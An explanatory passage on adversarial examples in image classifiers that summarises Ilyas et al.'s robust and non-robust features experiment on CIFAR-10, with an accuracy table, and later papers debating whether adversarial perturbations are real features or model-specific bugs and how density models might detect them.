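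In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether adversarial changes to an image carry real information. They distinguished robust features, which still predict the label after a small attack, from non-robust features, which predict it on normal images but which an attacker can reverse with a tiny change.

Ilyas et al. (2019) altered every CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

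| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because the visible content consistently suggested the wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns the shape of a dog will classify real dogs as cats. The network could do well only by learning the faint patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

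An adversarial image may still have an abnormal density. A dog's shape with a cat's faint patterns may be a very unusual combination, even if both parts are common. But a density model can detect it only by learning how visible shapes and faint patterns go together. A model that mainly measures how predictable neighbouring pixels are could easily miss it.

Later papers disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than hidden artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are as useful as natural features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

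Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples work differently. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A density model trained only on images has no information about those blind spots, so it can detect a bug only if the altered image is improbable as an image.
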